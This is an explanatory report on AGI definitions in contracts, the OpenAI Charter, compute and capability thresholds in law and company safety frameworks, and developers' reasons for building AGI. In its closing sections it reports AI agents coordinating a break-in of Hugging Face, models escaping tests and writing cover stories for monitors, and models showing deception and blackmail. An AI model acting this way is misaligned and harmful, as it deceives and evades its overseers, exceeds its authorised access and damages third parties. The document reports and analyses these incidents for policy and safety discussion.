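The April announcement does not mention AGI, so readers had to infer from its phrase about technology progress that the clause had ended. Willison concluded that the clause was dead "as far as I can tell", and Foley read the phrase the same way. Taken literally, the phrase covers only OpenAI's payments. The announcement does not mention the expert panel or Microsoft's access to research methods, which had also depended on AGI. Brockman gave more direct confirmation in September when, according to Siegler, he told reporters that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. As OpenAI's president, Brockman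 should know, so the whole clause has almost certainly gone.

Brockman announced the AGI era about four months after the term had stopped affecting OpenAI's largest partnership, so he was probably not trying to escape from Microsoft. He also did not have to defend the claim to a panel or a partner with money at stake.

The fixed dates abandon the clause's original purpose. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will have a licence to it for several years. Arguably, though, the clause had already stopped serving that purpose when OpenAI turned its business into a for-profit public benefit corporation, because keeping AGI from Microsoft would no longer have kept it out of commercial hands.

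### The promise to stop and assist

In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before it does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Keeping this promise would require OpenAI to give up much more than a share of revenue. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. With one fewer rival, the leading project would have more time to test its systems.

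Before anyone could apply the Charter's typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", they would have to settle several questions:

- What is AGI? A rival might have a 60 percent chance of reaching it within two years if only office work counts, but a 10 percent chance if manual work counts too.
- What is success? It could mean building AGI or building it safely, and a reckless project might be likely to do the first and unlikely to do the second.
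- Whose estimate of the chance counts? Even odds fall right in the middle of the range that Lifland and colleagues give for AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028.
- Which projects are value-aligned and safety-conscious? A company might publish a careful safety plan and still race.
- What would OpenAI have to do? It might only have to stop training new models, or it might also have to withdraw ChatGPT and hand over its chips.

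Even the two-year trigger is only a suggestion. OpenAI said it would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements", so the promise also depends on later negotiations with the rival.

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 shows how little the clause requires in practice. If OpenAI had believed the forecast, it would have had some reason to ask whether Anthropic had triggered the clause. But it could have answered that Anthropic was too optimistic, that powerful AI is not the same as AGI, or that Anthropic was not ahead. Any of these would have let OpenAI keep competing without clearly breaking its promise.

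OpenAI can also make the promise lapse by claiming that it has already reached AGI, because the clause applies only if another project comes close to AGI "before we do". Brockman has said he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, and if he is right, no rival can get there first. But GPT-6 Astra does not meet the Charter's own definition of AGI, so by that definition the promise still applies.

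### What the 2026 principles changed

On 26 April 2026, the day before the new Microsoft terms, Sam Altman published new principles for OpenAI. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project. The new principles omit that promise, but they contain no statement that they replace the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026 with the promise intact.

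The closest replacement for the old promise is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure they have solved serious alignment, safety or societal problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the old promise in one way, because it could apply even when OpenAI is in the lead. But it is only an expectation, and Altman does not say which problems would be serious enough, who would decide they had been solved, or whether OpenAI would stop work in the meantime.

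There are reasonable arguments for giving up OpenAI's old promise to stop competing and help another project reach AGI first. Desmarais quotes a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the answer was "for no one to have the ring". If the main danger is one group controlling AGI, helping a single project finish first could make things worse. And because several companies are close together, the others would keep racing if OpenAI withdrew.

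Altman could have made this case openly. In the same document, he promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not mention the stop-and-assist clause. If he meant to end that clause, leaving it out broke the promise.

OpenAI has also repeatedly revised the mission statement in its tax filings, which the US tax authority can use to judge whether the nonprofit deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that in 2018, the year of the Charter, OpenAI removed a line about building AI "as part of a larger community". It added the word "safely" in 2022, then in 2024 cut the statement to one sentence that did not mention safety. Revising a mission statement is not wrong in itself, but these changes show that little stops an organisation from changing a promise it alone wrote.

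### Elon Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk sued OpenAI and asked the court to find that GPT-4 was AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, so he argued that it did not extend to GPT-4. Musk had donated $38 million to OpenAI around its launch in 2015, and he first sued in March 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

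A judge would at least have had no financial interest in whether GPT-4 counted as AGI. But Musk would probably have lost on this point, because GPT-4 was far from outperforming people at most economically valuable work. If the court had used the reported contract instead of the Charter, he would also have had to show that the model could generate $100 billion in profit.

The court never decided the question. Musk refiled the suit in federal court a few months later, and it went to trial in spring 2026 over whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. Musk claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which OpenAI argued had time limits of three and two years respectively, according to Free Press Journal. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed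 and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict came three weeks after Microsoft and OpenAI announced their new terms. By then, even a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have had little effect on the partnership's future.

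### What makes a commitment usable?

Other people can rely on a commitment only if they can tell when it applies, someone other than the promisor can settle disputes about it, and everyone knows what must happen next. OpenAI's commitments meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Commitment | Trigger | Judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft licence (2019) | AGI, with two public descriptions | OpenAI's board | Microsoft has no rights to AGI |
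| Microsoft agreement (2023, as reported) | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profit, among other things | OpenAI's board | Microsoft loses rights, perhaps only after 2030 |
| Microsoft agreement (October 2025) | AGI, by an unpublished definition | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity and payments end |
| Microsoft agreement (April 2026) | Dates and a payment cap | Anyone with a calendar and the accounts | Payments or licence end |
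| Stop-and-assist clause (2018) | Only an example, which depends on AGI | OpenAI | Stop competing and assist, with details to follow |
| Altman's principles (2026) | Serious problems, not specified | OpenAI | Cooperate, and perhaps wait |

The commercial terms became usable because Microsoft could refuse to sign. It had money at stake, saw the contract, and reportedly held up OpenAI's restructuring to get better terms. No one had similar power over the promise in the Charter. The public might suffer if OpenAI ignored that promise, but could not withhold consent or demand a clearer trigger. Musk's case also shows that an independent judge helps only if someone with a right to complain does so in time.

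OpenAI could write a clearer version of the stop-and-assist clause. For instance, it could promise to halt large training runs for a year and lend a rival a quarter of its computing power if an outside evaluator found that the rival's best system scored at least 60 percent on the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's best scored below 50 percent. Developers already publish scores on this index, such as Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3 percent, so outsiders could follow how close the clause was to taking effect.

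This version would have problems too. A system could be dangerous long before it did 60 percent of freelance projects well, or could pass that mark without being especially dangerous. OpenAI could also train its models for the test to keep their scores from falling behind the rival's, and the rival might hide its best system. The outside evaluator would need access to both companies' unreleased models and the power to change the test when it stopped measuring what mattered.

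## What do laws and safety rules use in place of AGI?

Laws and safety rules mostly use thresholds that don't require anyone to decide whether a model is AGI, a question Microsoft and OpenAI spent almost seven years negotiating over. The main AI laws in Europe and California use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The companies' own safety rules mostly use capability thresholds, which are specific dangerous abilities that trigger extra safeguards when a model shows them.

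The laws keep the breadth in the idea of AGI but leave out nearly everything about skill. The EU's AI Act calls a model "general-purpose", according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, if it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. California's law covers models "designed for generality of output". Neither definition compares the model with people, so the chatbots of 2023 already fit both.

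### Compute thresholds

Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and developers can estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of data. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

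The provider then has to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce the risks it poses to the EU as a whole. These risks include loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

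California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The law, listed in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, sets two tiers of duty, neither of which requires developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model. Any developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which matters because a company's strongest model may be unreleased.

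| Training operations | Duties in the EU | Duties under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 | Usually documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | None |
| More than 10^25 | Also notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | None |
| More than 10^26 | The same | A report with each model and incident reports, plus a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |

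A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations has three times the training compute of the European threshold and 30 percent of the Californian one. In the EU, its provider has the full set of duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced. In California, it is not a "frontier model", and a developer that has never trained or started training a larger model has no duties under SB 53, even if it earns billions of dollars a year.

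Later training can change this, because California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) towards the total. The developer would cross California's threshold after adding more than 7 × 10^25 operations, over twice what it used originally. If a different company modified the model, that company would count as a provider in its own right under the Commission's guidelines only if it used more than 10^25 operations, which is a third of the original computation and far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

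### What compute misses

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year. It has to favour definitions that are simple to use, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. "AGI" would be a poor fit for all three criteria, because nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, and people with full access to GPT-6 Astra still disagree about whether it qualifies as AGI.

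Compute works much better as a threshold. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points to the AI Act's reasoning that providers should know in advance when they will cross the threshold, because training a large model takes so much planning. Outsiders have a harder time verifying the figure because the developer keeps the records, but they at least have a number to check.

The trouble is that compute measures what goes into a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine compute thresholds. Efficiency has the most predictable effect. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every h years, an ability that takes C operations today will fall to a threshold L after

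h × log2(C/L) years.

Suppose training a model with a certain ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today, and the requirement halves every year. A developer could build a model with that ability without exceeding California's threshold after one year, and without exceeding the EU's after 4.3 years. The model would be just as dangerous as its predecessor, and more companies could afford to train it.

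Distillation means training a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it much of the large model's ability with far less training of its own. Reinforcement learning is less of a problem for California, which counts it, but no training threshold counts what happens after training ends. Changing the software around Astra greatly improved its results on the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3 without any more training, and better software could presumably improve a model's hacking in the same way.

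A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As companies use more computation, models well behind the leaders will exceed 10^25 operations and trigger duties meant for the most advanced. European law allows for both kinds of error. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data among the criteria the Commission must consider. Compute is therefore only a starting presumption in the EU, although 36 people cannot examine many exceptions closely.

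SB 53 gives no one such a power to add a dangerous model below the threshold. California's legislators wrote into the law that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation. The yearly review can only recommend a new threshold to the legislators. The Commission must change its threshold when technology makes this necessary, but the text in force in July 2026 still had the original 10^25.

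Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas complains that many bills treat AI as "a static, uniform technology". In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, Frazier (2026) recommends sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. A sunset clause would suit a compute threshold well, because legislators would have to revisit the number. Frazier also notes that startups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them compliance costs.

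### Capability thresholds

SB 53 also depends on capabilities, though less directly. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things, none of which requires AGI: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

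The law does not specify how capable a model must be to pose such a risk. Large developers must set those thresholds themselves, in the frameworks they publish. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had frameworks before the law required them. The companies revise these frameworks often, so the dates in this table matter.

| Framework | Abilities that trigger safeguards | Who judges | If competitors do not take the same care |
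|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | An internal advisory group recommends and OpenAI's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee | OpenAI may relax its requirements, but must say so publicly |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and early signs that a model could undermine human control | Google's internal governance bodies | Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures |
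| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Help with chemical or biological weapons, automated research, opportunities for serious sabotage | Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer | Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone |

The thresholds for AI research come closest to a threshold for AGI. In OpenAI's framework, which has a "High" and a "Critical" level, a model can reach Critical for self-improvement by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. The top of METR's range for Anthropic, a threefold speed-up, would fall well short of that fivefold threshold, although the periods and companies differ. Whether a model has reached the threshold is a much more useful question to argue about than whether Astra is AGI, because both sides would know what to measure.

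The frameworks' requirements to halt development are weaker than they might seem. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The February 2026 version replaced this with an intention to delay development if Anthropic is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant. When several companies are close together, each can reasonably deny being the leader, so perhaps none will ever have to stop. OpenAI's framework lets it relax a safeguard in response to a competitor, but only if it confirms that the danger has really changed and keeps its own protections stronger than the competitor's. All three companies have made their caution depend partly on what their rivals do.

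The other weakness is that the companies judge themselves. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares a definition of AGI written by an interested company to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which is suspect even if its technical content is good. The comparison fits these frameworks even better, because they are safety standards and each company wrote its own. SB 53 enforces the promises with civil penalties, but it lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company could raise a threshold just before its next model would cross it and stay within the law, as long as it explained the change.

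Capability tests can also miss an ability that a model has, as ARC Prize's standard harness partly did with Astra. If a model fails a test of whether it can help make a pathogen, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. A company that wants to release the model has a strong incentive to conclude that it lacks the ability.

Even so, capability thresholds address the right question. A small distilled model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would cross them but probably stay below every compute threshold. The main problem with capability thresholds is who applies them, and outside testing could fix much of that.

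### Combining the two

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei proposes using compute to decide which models need testing, and dangerous abilities to decide which ones the government can block. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. The government could block a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in one of these areas. Amodei compares this to how aviation authorities certify airplanes.

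Under this arrangement, a developer can tell from its training plan whether a model will need a test, and the decision to block a release depends on what the model can do. But a dangerous model below the compute threshold would never be tested. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the model trained with 3 × 10^25 would go to market untested, however much information about viruses it could provide.

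Amodei defines powerful AI in detail and writes in the same essay that it is likely within a year or two if current trends continue, but he does not make it a trigger for regulation. OpenAI (2026) takes a similar approach in its June public policy agenda. The agenda opens with the company's mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity, but its requests to governments concern "the most capable frontier models", catastrophic risks and progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. OpenAI supports SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Once there is a comprehensive federal law, the company wants it to replace state rules on the same risks.

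Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). As of 4 December, none was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, as OpenAI would prefer. They differ in what else they would do:

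| Proposal | Sponsor and status | Main difference | What someone would have to determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan; revised bill, not law | No binding federal safety standards | Whether a particular model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff; not law | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Which models count as advanced, before release |
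| SAFE AI Act | One Republican backer; discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | How fast capabilities are growing |

The proposals therefore need different kinds of definition. Prior approval could use a compute threshold, so that developers know which of their models need a licence. The power to block dangerous models requires a capability standard. A limit on the growth of capabilities would be the hardest to apply, because it requires a scale for measuring them as well as a threshold. In late 2026, scores on the Remote Labor Index were rising fast, while Astra's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems left almost no room for improvement. A regulator could find explosive growth or hardly any, depending on which benchmark it used.

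### Official texts that use the words

The term "artificial general intelligence" does appear in American law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI and defined AGI for the committee's purposes. The committee studies where advanced AI may be heading, what rival countries are doing and how the military should prepare. A loose definition does little harm here, because a misplaced boundary may make the committee's report less useful but doesn't change any company's legal rights.

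On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in their official communications. Trump explained that "it's not artificial, it's super", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order takes its definition of Super Intelligence from the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set, so it includes spam filters and software that recommends films.

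The order changes the government's vocabulary but not which technologies federal law covers, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term. Wiley expects some practical problems if federal terms come to differ from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance rules.

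The order may still affect the law. As Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition, which Congress would have to pass. Representative Ted Lieu of California has promised that Congress will use "SI" only for a frontier language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence". Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies have mostly complied with Trump's order, but Giella found both terms on some of their websites. For example, a State Department page introduces its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then goes back to "AI".

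Technology executives signed a separate accord on the same day, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the order and the accord as evidence that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

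Although the accord is about superintelligence, it does not need to define the term, because its commitments apply to the companies that signed it. A list of names is even easier to apply than a compute threshold. But the list leaves out any company that declines to sign or does not exist yet, and the commitments are voluntary.

### Does the law need a definition of AGI?

Most of what legislators have done so far does not depend on a definition of AGI. Europe can require testing and California can require incident reports without anyone agreeing on what AGI is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that somebody must settle the definition before anyone can judge claims that AGI has arrived, but it limits this argument to rules and contracts triggered by AGI, which excludes a rule about helping to make pathogens. Leaving AGI out of a rule also prevents a company from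 escaping its duties by disputing what the term means, as OpenAI could with its promise to stop competing with a rival that nears AGI first and to assist it instead.

Banning superintelligence is different because the ban has to identify what it forbids. Senator Bernie Sanders called for such a ban in the first week of December 2026, along with a pause on advanced AI. If Congress combined his proposal with the definition in Trump's order, the ban would cover even spam filters. Lieu's "high bar" is presumably much closer to what Sanders means, but developers could not use it to determine which training runs to cancel.

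The AI Futures Project's definition, based on how far a system outperforms the best humans, is more exact. But no one could measure that lead until the system had been built, and by then the ban would have failed. A ban therefore needs an earlier sign. Legislators could forbid training runs above some very high number of operations, or forbid companies from automating AI research with AI to the point where it speeds up by more than a stated amount.

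So a ban could use the same substitutes as the existing laws, without needing a settled theory of intelligence. But it would make the same errors, with much more serious consequences. A developer that California's law covers unnecessarily has to publish some reports, but under a ban it would have to give up its product, and perhaps the medical research that depended on it. An error in the other direction could allow the system the ban was meant to prevent. A limit on compute would also become less effective as training became more efficient. If Congress capped training at 10^27 operations and the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a system that takes 10^28 operations today would fit under the cap in a little over three years.

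Supporters of a ban can propose one without defining superintelligence perfectly, just as the EU chose 10^25 without perfectly defining high impact capabilities. But they have to name a limit that developers can recognise in advance, and give someone the authority to lower it and to catch dangerous systems that stay below it. The Commission already has roughly these powers over testing and reporting. Giving a regulator the same discretion over what anyone may build would be a much bigger step, and a vague definition would make it harder for a court to tell whether the regulator had exceeded its powers.

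## Why do developers build AGI while warning that it is dangerous?

A ban on superintelligence would stop companies whose own leaders have warned about the technology for years. Since the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and their companies have issued longer and more specific warnings.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. He thinks a competent security official would call this perhaps the "single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". These people might have hostile aims of their own, or terrorists or a dictator might use them. Even if they were peaceful, they might put most people out of work.

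Amodei rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power, because neat theories about training have often failed to predict how models behave. His own worry relies less on theory, since models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating for reasons developers don't fully understand. Some such behaviour could prove both persistent and destructive in a system capable enough to act on it. He nonetheless thinks the odds of overcoming the risks are good. By June, however, he was writing that "the risks are clearly here", and that the strongest systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes.

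OpenAI's warnings became more urgent over the summer. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited two signs of growing risk: OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, and its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

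On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The promise does not cover AGI, which Brockman believes OpenAI has already reached. Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how much smarter than people superintelligence may be, but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

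### The incidents of 2026

The warnings were mostly forecasts until July this year, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

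The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that more capable agents with the same aims could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet. This forecast comes from the head of a competing company, Anthropic, but he adds that milder incidents have happened there too.

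Other evidence supports him on that point. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both seen models escape from test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cybersecurity tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. This evidence shows that several developers have lost control of their models during tests they had set up themselves, though it doesn't show that AI could defeat humanity.

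Some of the developers' own employees are alarmed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several fear that executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it has new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may hold back even when this is costly.

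"Many employees" is imprecise, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. But others have said similar things under their own names. In July Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Six reasons for building

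The simplest reason is the benefits they expect. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has a personal reason to think that delay leads to deaths. Altman expects general AI to let most people live more meaningful lives than most can today, partly through new scientific discoveries.

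Another argument is that a careful developer at the front makes everyone safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how developers train models, test them and hold them back, rather than being fixed. A careful company can publish its safety methods for others to copy and put pressure on its rivals through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He admits that it works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

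Developers also argue that safety research needs capable models. In September Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

OpenAI's most distinctive reason is gradual release, which it calls iterative deployment. Altman argues that society has to encounter each level of AI ability, understand it and adapt before the next arrives. As models get better at hacking, for example, people can use them to secure important software. If a developer built AGI in secret and released it all at once, nobody else would have time to prepare.

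Amodei argues on geopolitical grounds that democracies should get powerful AI first. He thinks that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, and that an autocracy with powerful AI might be able to make its repression permanent. If democracies deny their rivals advanced chips, they can use some of the resulting lead to build more carefully.

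Altman is more concerned about power within society. He writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold that power in a decentralised way. OpenAI therefore aims to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible".

Each of these arguments depends on several premises:

| Reason | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Health and prosperity | The benefits require AI this general; regulators and hospitals can turn discoveries into treatments; most people share the gains; the risk is low enough |
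| A careful developer | Others would build AGI anyway; the company really is more careful; its example improves rivals' safety by more than its success speeds them up |
| Safety research | Weaker models do not show the important failures; lessons carry over to stronger models; each new model teaches researchers more than it adds to the danger |
| Gradual release | Each step is small; the public sees models close to the frontier; people can recover from the harm at each step and respond before the next |
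| Democracies first | AI will decide the balance of power; autocracies will not stop; a lead can last; democracies remain democratic |
| Wide access | Customers gain real power from a model that a company controls; the strongest models reach them; misuse by many is less dangerous than control by a few |

Some of the reasons conflict. Giving more people access to general AI makes it harder to keep the technology from authoritarian governments. Amodei concedes that the need to stay ahead of autocracies is in tension with taking time to build safely. He also concedes that democracies could use the same tools against their own citizens as against autocracies.

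There is decent evidence that some developers are more careful than others. Axios reports safety grades in which Anthropic and OpenAI got As and Bs in several areas, while xAI and Meta showed no evidence of more than minimal investment in safety research. But the gap between the top three companies and the rest was widening, when the race to the top should have narrowed it if it were working across the industry.

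### Does safety research need frontier models?

The incidents of 2026 support the claim that weak models do not show the important failures. Hundreds of agents can't organise an attack if none of them can carry out a plan, so no experiment on the chatbots of 2023 could have revealed this behaviour. Mills' sources also describe advanced models that hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them, which a model can do only if it reasons fairly well.

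But the need to study capable models, though a good reason for having built today's, is a poor reason for hurrying to build their successors. Amodei calls the current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how AI can go wrong. If he is right, researchers could work for years on the models that already exist. He now wants to slow down himself, and thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

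A developer could answer that each generation of models fails in new ways that nobody can study in advance. That is probably true, but it will be just as true of every later generation, so on its own it would justify building forever. The argument is more persuasive if the developer has to deal with the failures it has already found before moving on. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes something close to this. Its guidelines would require a developer to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

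Researchers also have to learn enough from each new model to more than offset the danger it adds. Suppose a company's best model has a capability of 10 on some scale, and the company's safety methods can handle models up to 8. The company might learn enough from a new model with a capability of 13 to handle models up to 10, but its best model would then be 3 points beyond what it can handle instead of 2.

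Pachocki doubts that labs can keep scaling responsibly at full speed, and Mills' sources say the gap between AI's abilities and human control is still widening. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, an insider, as saying that researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". The research may well have been worth doing, since nobody knows how much less researchers would understand without frontier models, but it has not kept up with the danger.

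The argument also does not require several companies to race each other. A single frontier developer could support much of the same work by giving outside researchers access to its models. METR's investigators had such access at OpenAI for six days, and Anthropic has promised outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.

### Does gradual release let society adapt?

Altman's example of gradual release is GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI was nervous about publishing the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. Altman now thinks the worry was misplaced, but says it led OpenAI to its strategy of gradual release. Because GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, it is weak evidence that the strategy will work with dangerous models.

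Better evidence comes from 2026. In June, Amodei wrote that policymakers had become more open to regulating AI after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made the risks to computer security obvious. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which was about to release Astra, planned to give the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities only to trusted testers at first. This gives defenders a chance to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools.

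Gradual release works less well when a company keeps its best models internal. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was heavily using a model for coding and other work that it had no plans to release. The company described this model as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, though not a leap. By November, Mills' sources described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Society can't adapt to models it has never seen. Hugging Face, for instance, could not prepare for the models that attacked it, because OpenAI had not released them.

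The same gap weakens Altman's argument about spreading power, since OpenAI's customers get a less capable model than its staff do. Keeping a dangerous model internal may still be the right decision, but as Anthropic told Mills, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". And if the companies reserve their best models for themselves, they can no longer rely on gradual release to prepare everyone else.

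Releasing models promptly would help only if people had time to respond. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act. If a company releases a stronger model every four months and a law takes two years to pass, legislators who start work when a model comes out will finish six models later. Programmers can repair software much faster, so gradual release is better suited to addressing security flaws than mass unemployment.

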